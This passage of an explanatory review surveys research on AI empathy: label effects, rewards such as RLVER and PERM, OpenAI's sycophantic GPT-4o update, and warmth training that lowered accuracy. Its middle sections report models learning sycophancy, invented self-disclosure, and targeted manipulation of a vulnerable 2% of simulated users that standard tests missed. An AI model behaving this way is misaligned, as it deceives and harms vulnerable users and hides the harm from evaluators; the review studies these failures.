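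The penalty for the AI label depends on what kind of empathy a reply offers. People seem fairly willing to believe that an AI has understood them, but less willing to believe that it feels anything for them. In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to emphasise either understanding the person's emotions, sharing them, or caring about the person. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label hardly mattered for replies that emphasised understanding, but it lowered the ratings of those that emphasised sharing or caring. Zhao found a similar pattern when participants rated these aspects of a single reply separately. In the table above, too, the label lowered the sense of connection most and the belief that the reply had captured what the person said least.

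An AI label can also change what the recipient does. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 students exchange increasingly personal answers with a partner. Other students, or a language model playing invented students, had written the partner's answers beforehand. When participants believed they were talking to a person, the model's deeply personal answers made them feel closer than the real students' answers did. Labeling the partner as an AI reduced this closeness without eliminating it, and led participants to write shorter answers. If users of an assistant do the same, the assistant has less information with which to understand them.

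Kleinert and colleagues attribute the model's success to how much it disclosed about itself, but it had no life to disclose. An assistant that is open about being an AI can't honestly create closeness this way, even if the method works well with people who don't know they're talking to an AI.

### Choosing a person and rating the AI higher

In everyday life, people usually decide whom to turn to before they read any reply. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave participants that choice. In the first two of four studies, participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. Undergraduate research assistants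 wrote the human replies, and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies.

The third study used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose a source for the reply to each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these situations, one from each source the participant had chosen.

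| Study | Participants | Chose a human | AI's lead in feeling heard (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 (all ratings combined) |
| 2: imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3: selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| 4: participants' own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Both effects are fairly modest. An even split between the AI and a human would be 50%, and about a quarter of participants in the fourth study chose the AI most of the time. The AI's lead was also much smaller when the human replies were good or the situations were real.

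The two results are compatible because people choose between decks based on what they expect and want from the source, but they rate the reply they got. Some of what people want from a human isn't in the reply. When Rubin and colleagues offered an immediate AI reply or a slower human one, many participants waited for the human. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some would wait just to have a person read what they had written, even if that person never answered. No rating of a reply can capture that preference. Wenger and colleagues found that the AI had no reliable advantage over high-quality human replies on the two ratings that come closest, connection to the responder and authenticity.

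The comparison also leaves out the situations in which participants least wanted an AI reply, because they rated AI replies only when they had chosen the AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, dealt with this by asking people which source they wanted and then assigning one at random. Participants spent five minutes texting about an emotional experience with either another participant or an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in the other), and knew which it was. The AI's support received higher ratings than the human's only among people who had wanted the AI.

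That finding explains much of the paradox. The others may still have benefited from talking to the AI, but they didn't find it better than talking to a stranger. Before the conversation, participants on average expected a human to be more supportive than the AI but also more judgmental, and these two expectations best predicted which one they chose. Someone who turns to a chatbot to avoid being judged may therefore like qualities in it that matter less to someone who wanted a person.

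A developer training an assistant would use ratings of how understood people felt. Reward training compares AI replies only with each other, not with a person's reply, so the reward can keep rising while the user would still rather have talked to a person. If the ratings come only from people who chose to confide in an AI, they will probably overstate how understood users feel when they turned to it because nobody else was available.

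### What users report

The experiments mostly used a single reply or a short exchange. Suh and colleagues collected conversations in which 109 information workers rated each reply and the conversation as a whole. The workers knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, but they could still tell more empathic replies from less empathic ones. They particularly valued replies that showed an understanding of their perspective and fitted their situation. One poor reply could substantially lower the rating of a whole conversation.

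Participants also explained their ratings by personal expectations that didn't appear anywhere in the conversation, which makes the ratings hard for anyone else to predict. A language model predicting the ratings on a five-level scale was right 49% of the time, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the real ratings (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation). These predictions are better than guessing but a weak substitute for asking the recipient.

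Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 chatbot users, most of whom thought that an AI couldn't resonate with them or care about them, both of which they considered essential to human empathy. Yet they described the chatbots' understanding as deep and specific to their circumstances, and it led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. So people can feel understood by a chatbot, and act on that feeling, without believing that it cares about them. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot.

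### Does empathy have to cost something?

The psychologist Anat Perry, a coauthor of the Rubin study, argues in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) that human empathy matters partly because it takes effort. A friend who stays up late to talk about the row with the sister gives up time and energy that she could have spent on someone else, which shows the user that they matter to her. An AI gives up nothing to reply and would respond just as readily to anyone, so its reply doesn't show the user that they matter to it.

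Perry has since developed the argument in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), which proposes that empathy also changes what people expect from a relationship. The friend's late night makes it more likely that she will be there next month. On this view, people are not irrational to rate identical words lower after learning that an AI wrote them, because they have lost information about the future.

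Setting aside whether an AI can be empathic, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argue in *In praise of empathic AI* that people can benefit from its expressions of empathy even when they believe the empathy is simulated, much as viewers become attached to characters on television. They add that an AI doesn't tire of listening or avoid strangers. But they call it dishonest and manipulative to deploy such systems without telling users, and they accept that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular.

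If Perry is right, people should value the same words less when they are labeled as AI-written, particularly when the words express care. They should also value a human reply less if they suspect that an AI helped to write it. The experiments support both predictions about labeled replies. Rubin and colleagues also found the predicted effect of suspicion, though Zhao's much smaller study found no clear effect.

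In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have been answering as though the AI were a person, or they may not have considered that its replies took no effort. But in the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies, so people seem to give an AI's effort some weight, but less than a human's. Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with Wenger and Cameron, adds that the gap between human and AI replies was much smaller when both seemed effortful.

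If Inzlicht and colleagues are right, people who know they are reading an AI's words should still feel heard, and the experiments support this. Scores of 5.13 out of 7 and 8.46 out of 10 for replies labeled as AI are hard to explain if empathy is worthless unless it demands something of the giver. The experiments therefore support a limited version of each position. Knowing that an AI wrote the reply removes some of its value, mostly the part that depends on being cared for, but leaves much of the sense of being understood.

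Recipients' ratings can't settle whether it is good for people to still feel understood when they know an AI wrote the reply. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical reply to Perry, argues against judging empathy only by the recipient's attitude towards whoever offers it. A parent's empathy is valuable to a child whatever the child thinks of it, and therapy can be valuable to someone who avoids it because they dislike psychologists. The same reasoning should make developers cautious about high ratings, because a recipient could also be wrong that a reply helped them.

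The penalty may shrink as people get used to AI. In the news release about Yin and colleagues' experiment, Wakslak said the penalty was smaller among people who felt positively about AI. But Cameron told Penn State that frequent users of AI didn't seem more willing to choose empathy from it.

### Can developers train on blinded ratings?

Suppose that a developer collects ratings from recipients who don't know that an AI wrote the replies, and trains a disclosed assistant on them. The label effect wouldn't matter if it lowered every reply's score by the same amount, $c$. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two rewards matters, and

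$$(r_1-c)-(r_2-c)=r_1-r_2$$

The developer would overestimate how understood users feel, but would still rank the replies correctly, and training needs only the ranking.

However, $c$ isn't the same for every reply. Suppose the user who fell out with their sister could receive either "My heart aches for you, and I'm here for you" or "It hurts that she told them before you were ready." In an invented example, blinded recipients give these replies rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, so about 62% prefer the first. If the AI label lowers the first reward by 0.8 and the second by only 0.1, they become 1.2 and 1.4, and only 45% prefer the first. The direction of this change follows from Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label hurts expressions of care more than expressions of understanding. Training on the blinded ratings would push the assistant towards claims of feeling that its users will discount.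 In the worst case, it would learn to invent a personal history, as the model in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment did on request.

None of these experiments had both blinded and informed recipients rank the same set of AI replies, so we don't know how often their rankings would differ. Blinded ratings are probably good enough for finding replies that capture what the user said, where the AI label matters least, but they are a poor guide to how much warmth an assistant should express when users know it is an AI. Developers have little reason to accept that limitation, since they can easily tell recipients that an AI wrote the reply, which puts them in the same position as the assistant's users.

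## How have models been trained to make users feel understood?

Developers have trained models to make users feel understood, both deliberately and unintentionally. Several research groups have built rewards that estimate how a user feels about a reply, using a language model to play the user. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings, which can reward making users feel understood even when that isn't an explicit goal.

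### A simulated user with a changing mood

Researchers who build explicit rewards often compare their methods with RLVER ("reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards"). Wang, Ma and colleagues developed it at Tencent (*RLVER*, 2025). The assistant learns by having whole conversations with a user simulator.

Before each conversation, a language model invents a character. It starts from a few personality traits and three sentences of small talk, and adds a name, an age, a job, hobbies and a way of speaking. It then writes a background story about something troubling the character, including what they have already tried and what kinds of reply would improve or worsen their mood. The character wants a heart-to-heart talk and has a hidden intention, which they can hint at but not reveal.

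Suppose the character is the user who fell out with their sister, and the hidden intention is to hear that the row wasn't their fault. After each reply, the simulator writes down what the assistant meant, whether that fits the character's goal and hidden intention, what the character is thinking and how they feel about the reply. It then adds a number from −10 to 10 to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt has the simulator write the character's next message using the new score, so the character becomes friendlier as the score rises and colder as it falls. At 100, the character says thank you and goodbye. If the score falls very low, the character leaves. Otherwise the conversation ends after at most ten turns.

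The reward for the whole conversation is the final emotion score, $e_T$, divided by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

If the score starts at 40 and three replies change it by 8, 6 and −4, the conversation ends at 50 and receives a reward of 0.5. The training algorithm then makes the replies in high-scoring conversations more likely.

"Verifiable" rewards usually come from programs that check answers, as in mathematics. Here the word means that the simulator gives written reasons for each change in the score, which makes the reward easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model's output. But there is no fact to check those reasons against, because the score is one model's prediction of how an invented person would feel.

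What the assistant learns depends heavily on what the characters want. The 500 training scenarios have eight hidden intentions:

| What the character secretly wants | Training scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agreement that they are not at fault | 66 |
| Guidance in reflecting on themselves | 66 |
| Critical analysis of the underlying problem | 66 |
| Deep empathy, not just comfort | 64 |
| An attentive listener | 63 |
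| An explanation of why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Advice that really helps | 58 |
| Sincere praise for what they did | 57 |

Half of these characters want analysis, advice or help with reflection, so the candid reply about the sister could score well with them. But 66 want the assistant to agree that they did nothing wrong, and agreeing raises the reward whether or not they were at fault, which directly encourages sycophancy.

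The assistant never sees the hidden intention, so it has to work out from the conversation what the person wants and then supply it. This takes some empathic accuracy. However, when a user wants to hear that they are blameless, the reward for saying so doesn't depend on whether it is true. The assistant's instructions don't help with this either. They describe the conversation as a chat with a friend, in which the assistant's aim is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

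### What changed after RLVER training

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters. On the Sentient Benchmark, which averages the final emotion scores from 100 new scenarios, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. Training also raised the share of conversations that ended with the character fully satisfied from 2% to 42%, and reduced the share that ended in failure from 76% to 9%.

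That result came from a version that wrote out its reasoning before each reply. A version trained the same way but without this step scored 61.7, and models trained without it tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". The best version's scores for mathematics, coding and following instructions changed by less than two points, though none of those tests measures whether an assistant stays accurate when a user is upset.

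Wang, Ma and colleagues had a language model label the strategies in the replies to see how they had changed. Praise became much more common, "deep empathy" became about eight times as common, and advice stayed rare. "Deep empathy" covers four different strategies. An assistant can restate the user's problem, infer what the user hasn't said, say it would feel the same way, or tell a story from its own life. The first two show a grasp of the situation, but the third is closer to agreement, and the fourth is fiction when an AI does it. In one example from the labelling instructions, the supporter recalls crying under a quilt in the last year of high school. The results treat the category as a whole, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from understanding.

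Another experiment suggests that the simulator rewards warmth fairly easily. Wang, Ma and colleagues built a more demanding version, which was slower to reveal its needs and responded well to 33% of supportive strategies, compared with 52% for the standard one. Models trained with the demanding version did worse, even when it also ran the test. Among models that reasoned before replying, those trained with it scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 for those trained with the standard one. They suggest that the standard simulator can respond well to general encouragement even when a reply misses its goal, which gives a weak model something to learn from. This is a sensible way to start training, but it means an assistant can earn reward for kind wording without having understood the user.

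### Three judges and a bystander

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERM* that rewards based only on the user's reaction, such as RLVER's, favour superficial empathy and pleasing the user. Their alternative draws on the "empathy cycle", which the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described in 1981. In this cycle, a supporter grasps what another person is going through (resonation), then conveys that understanding (expression), and finally the other person feels understood (reception).

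In PERM, the assistant reads a message and writes an analysis of the user's situation, followed by a reply. GPT-4o-mini then acts as the judge. It scores the analysis for resonation and the reply for expression and reception, each on a five-point scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1. The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores:

$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{res}}}+\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\dfrac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}$$

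Suppose the assistant badly misreads the argument with the sister but writes a reply so warm that the judge expects the user to feel understood. It might score 0.2 for resonation and 1 for both expression and reception. A plain average would be 0.73, but the harmonic mean is $3/(5+1+1)$, or about 0.43, so warmth can't easily make up for a poor grasp of the situation.

A "bystander" judge also scores the reply from 0 to 1, ignoring how empathic it is. It considers whether the reply is useful, clear, concise, neutral and accurate. The total reward is

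$$r = r_{\text{emp}} + 0.5\,(R_{\text{bys}}-1)$$

where $R_{\text{bys}}$ is the bystander's score. A perfect score costs nothing. A score of 0.8 takes off $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, which lowers the reward in the example from 0.43 to 0.33.

The penalty targets flattery, repetition and emotional padding. When it was weak or absent, the assistant drifted towards "ingratiating or fawning responses" that left the problem unsolved. Removing it raised the score for warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but lowered the score for balancing emotional understanding with practical help from 13.4 to 12.5.

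Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured these effects on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence that a language model marks out of 100. The full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's overall score from 60.1 to 66.6. RLVER's released model, which started from the same base, scored 61.8. The researchers also removed each part of the reward in turn:

| Part removed | Overall score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
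| None | 66.6 | – |
| Resonation | 62.3 | 4.3 |
| Bystander penalty | 64.9 | 1.7 |
| Reception | 65.6 | 1.0 |
| Expression | 66.2 | 0.4 |

Removing the reception score, the part of the reward closest to felt understanding, made little difference. Removing the score for grasping the situation hurt results by far the most. This is some evidence that a developer could leave felt understanding out of the reward and lose very little. But the gaps at the bottom of the table could easily be noise, and reception and expression overlap, so keeping one may largely make up for removing the other.

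Resonation isn't quite empathic accuracy, because the judge has no access to what the user really felt. In one example, a mother named Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model's reply describes this as wonderful and includes a question about her plans. The PERM model's reply describes such moments as "a little bittersweet" and adds that she deserves the peace. Wang, Zheng and colleagues prefer the second reply because it recognises how tired she must be. They may be right, but her message mentions only peace and quiet. A real mother might simply have been happy, in which case a judge that looks for hidden feelings could reward the assistant for inventing them.

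The reward also doesn't measure how the user fares later. The reception judge predicts the user's immediate reaction to the reply, and its instructions favour replies that keep the user talking. A reply gets four points if the user feels that it identified their real worry and plans to try its advice. It gets five only if the user is also moved and eager to continue the conversation. So a reply that settles the question about the sister and prompts the user to phone her could score lower than one that leads to another hour of chat. The bystander's instructions instead favour concise replies that bring the conversation closer to a resolution, but its score is also based only on the text.

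PERM's main result with people is that they preferred its replies 70% of the time. The 68 participants compared pairs of replies to scenarios, such as a parent's dispute with a teenager over the dishes, rather than to their own messages, so their choices can't show that recipients felt more understood. They preferred PERM to a model trained on a general-purpose reward 72% of the time for handling the harder EQ-Bench3 scenarios well, but 50% of the time for empathy in everyday scenarios. The margins of error were about ten percentage points.

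Training took less than six hours on four graphics processors, and fees for the judge were less than $30, so small companies could easily do the same.

### Newer rewards

RLVER's reward is a single score for a whole conversation, so it doesn't identify which replies helped. *MICA* (2026) addresses this by treating the user's unmet needs for empathy as a point with three coordinates, where zero on all three means that nothing is missing. Each reply earns a reward equal to how much closer it brings the point to zero. For example, a reply that moves the point from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0) reduces its distance from zero from 5 to 4, so it earns 1. A poor reply therefore can't earn much just because the conversation was already going well.

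*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also gives feedback after each turn. Its simulator tracks how upset the user is and how much the user trusts the assistant. A final score of 0 means no overall change, 100 means a realistic good outcome and −100 means a clear breakdown. Training raised the small model Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to 22.4, but only to −4.9 without the feedback on individual turns.

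EIBench also includes "defense" scenarios, in which pleasing the user would be wrong. The user pressures the assistant, which should hold a necessary boundary while still calming the user down. Most of the 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested did well at comforting people, but all of them scored below zero on the defense scenarios, including the best models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from −21.4 to 0.2. That is encouraging, but the score is calculated only from the user's mood and trust, so it doesn't measure whether the assistant held the boundary.

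Other refinements change what the model practises or what its judge looks for. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps RLVER's type of reward but gives the assistant more practice with the users it satisfies about half the time. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has a model write new marking criteria at every turn, which might emphasise reassurance early in a conversation and practical help later. Huang and colleagues trained the model that writes the criteria on human annotators' comparisons of about 2,800 pairs of replies in conversations with real people. This brings human judgement into the reward, although the annotators were not the people who had asked for support.

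### Testing with the same simulator

RLVER's rise from 13.3 to 79.2 may not reflect a real improvement, because by default the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and the test. The test used new scenarios, so the assistant hadn't simply memorised its answers. But if DeepSeek-V3 is too easily pleased by encouragement, an assistant that learns to exploit this will score well with every new character DeepSeek-V3 plays.

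Huang and colleagues tested RLVER and PERM again with three other models as judges. Both methods had started from the same untrained model.

| Test | Judge | Untrained | RLVER | PERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 9.6 |
| Sentient Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 9.3 |
| Sentient Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 27.3 |
| EQ-Bench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.5 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
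| EQ-Bench3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| EQ-Bench3 | GPT-5.5 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 34.9 |

Between half and 70% of RLVER's gain on the Sentient Benchmark remains when a new judge replaces DeepSeek-V3, so the gain is clearly not just a quirk of that model. But RLVER hardly improves scores on EQ-Bench3. PERM improves scores moderately on EQ-Bench3 and negligibly on the Sentient Benchmark. Each method mainly improves performance on the test that most resembles its own reward. If either had made the model much better at understanding people in general, scores should have risen on both tests. PERM's result on the Sentient Benchmark could also be due to a difference in format, because PERM trained on single replies and the benchmark uses whole conversations.

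An empathy score can depend as much on the judge as on the model being tested. Huang and colleagues' best model scored 83.5 on EMPA, a third empathy test, when Gemini 2.5 Pro judged it and 38.4 when GPT-5.5 did. Zhu and colleagues found that models also rank higher when they play the simulated user themselves. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came third out of 15 when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. That switch moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro from tenth to second.

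Gains from training with one user simulator can carry over to another. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-Max as the user, then tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its score rose by about 40 points with the new simulator, compared with 45 with the training simulator. The score fell short most when the model was comforting users or building rapport. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two simulators may score warmth differently in these situations. If so, the score is least reliable in the situations where sounding kind helps the assistant most.

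People's judgements agree with the simulators' to a fair extent. Zhu and colleagues had annotators chat with pairs of anonymous models, using the same scenarios, and collected more than 4,000 comparisons. The annotators' ranking of the models had a rank correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. But none of these models had been trained on EIBench's reward, and Goodhart's law suggests that the agreement may not survive such training.

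Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on simulated feelings can produce conversations that people also consider better. They trained one version of Qwen3-8B with RLVER's approach and another with their own method. Three annotators then rated conversations from 0 to 4 for overall support, without knowing which model had produced them. The untrained model averaged 2.3, the RLVER version 3.0 and the version trained with Wei and colleagues' method 3.5. However, the annotators were reading conversations with simulated users, so they were judging how supportive the assistant seemed, not how understood anyone felt.

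One of these conversations also shows how the method can go wrong. A simulated illustrator is angry that her partner forgot the opening of her exhibition and calls her work a hobby. The RLVER model tells her that she is right and that he ignored her by choice. Her anger grows, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The newer model acknowledges that she wants someone to take her art seriously, and her score rises to 98. Agreement lowered the reward here, so the simulator doesn't always favour it. The RLVER model may have agreed because agreement had earned reward with other characters. Wei and colleagues chose this example to show the advantage of their method, so we can't infer from it how often this happens.

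None of the evaluations of RLVER, PERM or the methods from Zhu, Wei and Huang and their colleagues followed real users over time. Human participants compared replies, rated transcripts or acted out scenarios. No one has tested whether someone who confided in one of these models for a month would feel more understood or be any better off.

### ChatGPT and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of ratings making a model more likely to agree with users. OpenAI finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

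The update had added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Nobody asked users whether they felt understood, but a reply that takes their side in a painful family argument is likely to get a thumbs-up. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. It believed that the update as a whole had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A similar shift in weights let the agreeing reply about the sister outscore the candid one.

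OpenAI called this an early assessment. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. So the effect of the ratings can't be isolated from this episode, although OpenAI thought the ratings had probably made the problem worse.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". Users' approval had helped both to train the model and to justify its release. RLVER's test was circular in the same way, but it used a simulator instead of real people.

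OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was changing how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking users later is an improvement, because by then they may know whether the advice worked, but satisfaction is still a report of how they feel about the assistant. Someone who cut off a well-meaning sister on ChatGPT's advice might remain satisfied with it.

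### Telling users what they want to hear, one user at a time

A trial with a small group of users can also miss harm that affects only a few of them. Several months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could happen. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the scenarios.

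In one set of scenarios, simulated users treated the model as a therapist and discussed temptations such as drug use or violence. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the setup more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to behave appropriately with everyone else. It identified the 2% from their background descriptions, which hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't include these hints.

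Such a small group matters for a simple arithmetic reason. Suppose each user gives a reward of 1 for the kind of reply they prefer and 0 for the other kind.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages the 2% and advises the rest | 1.00 |

A model that gives everyone sound advice can gain the last 0.02 only by telling the two groups apart, and training will push it to do so if anything in the conversation distinguishes them. RLVER encourages a similar skill, because the assistant has to detect which characters want to hear that they are blameless.

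Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Many of the models that Williams and colleagues trained scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. One would expect this if the model misbehaves only with people who resemble the vulnerable users, since a general test includes few of them.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples, which at one point made up three quarters of the training data. In the therapy scenarios, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so they looked safer than they were. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. But in a scenario where a flight-booking system had failed, this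 filter only replaced one problem with another. The model learned to talk users out of travelling instead of claiming that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers also had one model write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but the result suggests that a developer can't rule out the problem by checking whether the reasoning expresses concern for the user.

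Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because exposing real people to such models would have been unethical, and wrote those users' preferences themselves. Their experiments therefore show what training does when some people reward harmful validation, but not how many people reward it.

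## Does training for warmth make an assistant less accurate?

Training an assistant to sound warmer can make it less accurate, particularly when the user is sad or mistaken. Researchers disagree about how much of the loss comes from the warmth itself. Training with rewards such as RLVER's can't isolate the effect of warmth, because those rewards also encourage anything else that pleases a simulated user. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried to change only the warmth.

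The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be more caring, validating and informal. They instructed it to preserve the replies' exact meaning and factual accuracy, and checked a sample of 50. They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-32B, and GPT-4o itself. The models learned by imitating these examples, without using rewards or users' reactions.

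Before and after this training, each model answered 500 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if the user were asking about a relative). It also answered 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

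*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary of the study, gives the example of asking a model whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models respond that this is a hoax, but a warm model might respond that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

### How much accuracy the models lost

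The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests: 8.6 percentage points more on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the conspiracy prompts and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the questions with added sentences in which the user expressed a feeling, described their relationship with the assistant or suggested a wrong answer.

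| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the assistant | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounts for the effect of emotion, since neither anger nor happiness made a significant difference. The false beliefs took the form "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The original models also made more errors when the user stated a false belief. When the user expressed no belief, the warm models already made about seven more errors per hundred questions than the original models, so only about four of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user.

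The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points, which the paper never derives. The average of 7.43 comes from a logistic regression in which warmth training multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{0.4266}$, or about 1.53. A model that originally erred with probability $p$ would then err with probability

$$p' = \frac{1.53\,p}{1-p+1.53\,p}$$

On plain questions, the average effect would raise an error rate of 4% to 6%, and one of 35% to 45%. The increase is at most 10.6 points from any starting rate, which is about the bottom of the abstract's range. An increase of 30 points would require the odds of an error to more than triple. The range probably describes particular models in their worst conditions, such as when a user was both emotional and wrong. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate",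 which uses the top of the range and reports percentage points as a percentage. A better summary for these models is about seven extra errors per hundred plain questions, and twelve per hundred when the user is sad.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and their mathematics with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on both. Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so its other errors may partly reflect general damage. For the larger models, the training apparently left their knowledge intact but changed their answers in conversation.

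The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals did. So although fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, that doesn't seem to be why the warm models promoted conspiracy theories.

Warm replies were shorter, but this explains little of the increase in errors. They averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, which may have left less room for correct information. Each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the gap of 143 characters accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the increase was still 6.99 points.

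The most important control was to fine-tune Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Cold training changed error rates by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of conditions. This is good evidence that, for these three models, neither the conversations nor fine-tuning itself caused the warm models' loss of accuracy. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o, because its cold training was unstable and required a lower learning rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small had no cold versions.

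Finally, instead of fine-tuning the same three models, the researchers instructed them to be warm. Errors often rose, by as much as 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama when the user stated a false belief, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy even without retraining.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), included the cold control for only two models and stated its conclusion more firmly. The final title's "can reduce accuracy" fits the evidence better.

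### Would any fine-tuning have done the same?

A cold reply isn't a neutral one, since being direct and concise might itself help a model to answer correctly. The missing comparison was a model fine-tuned on the original replies, with no rewriting. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran it. They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and trained three models of 8 billion parameters, once on the unaltered replies and once on warm ones. Averaging their results for TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA gives these losses of accuracy:

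| Model | Trained on unaltered replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
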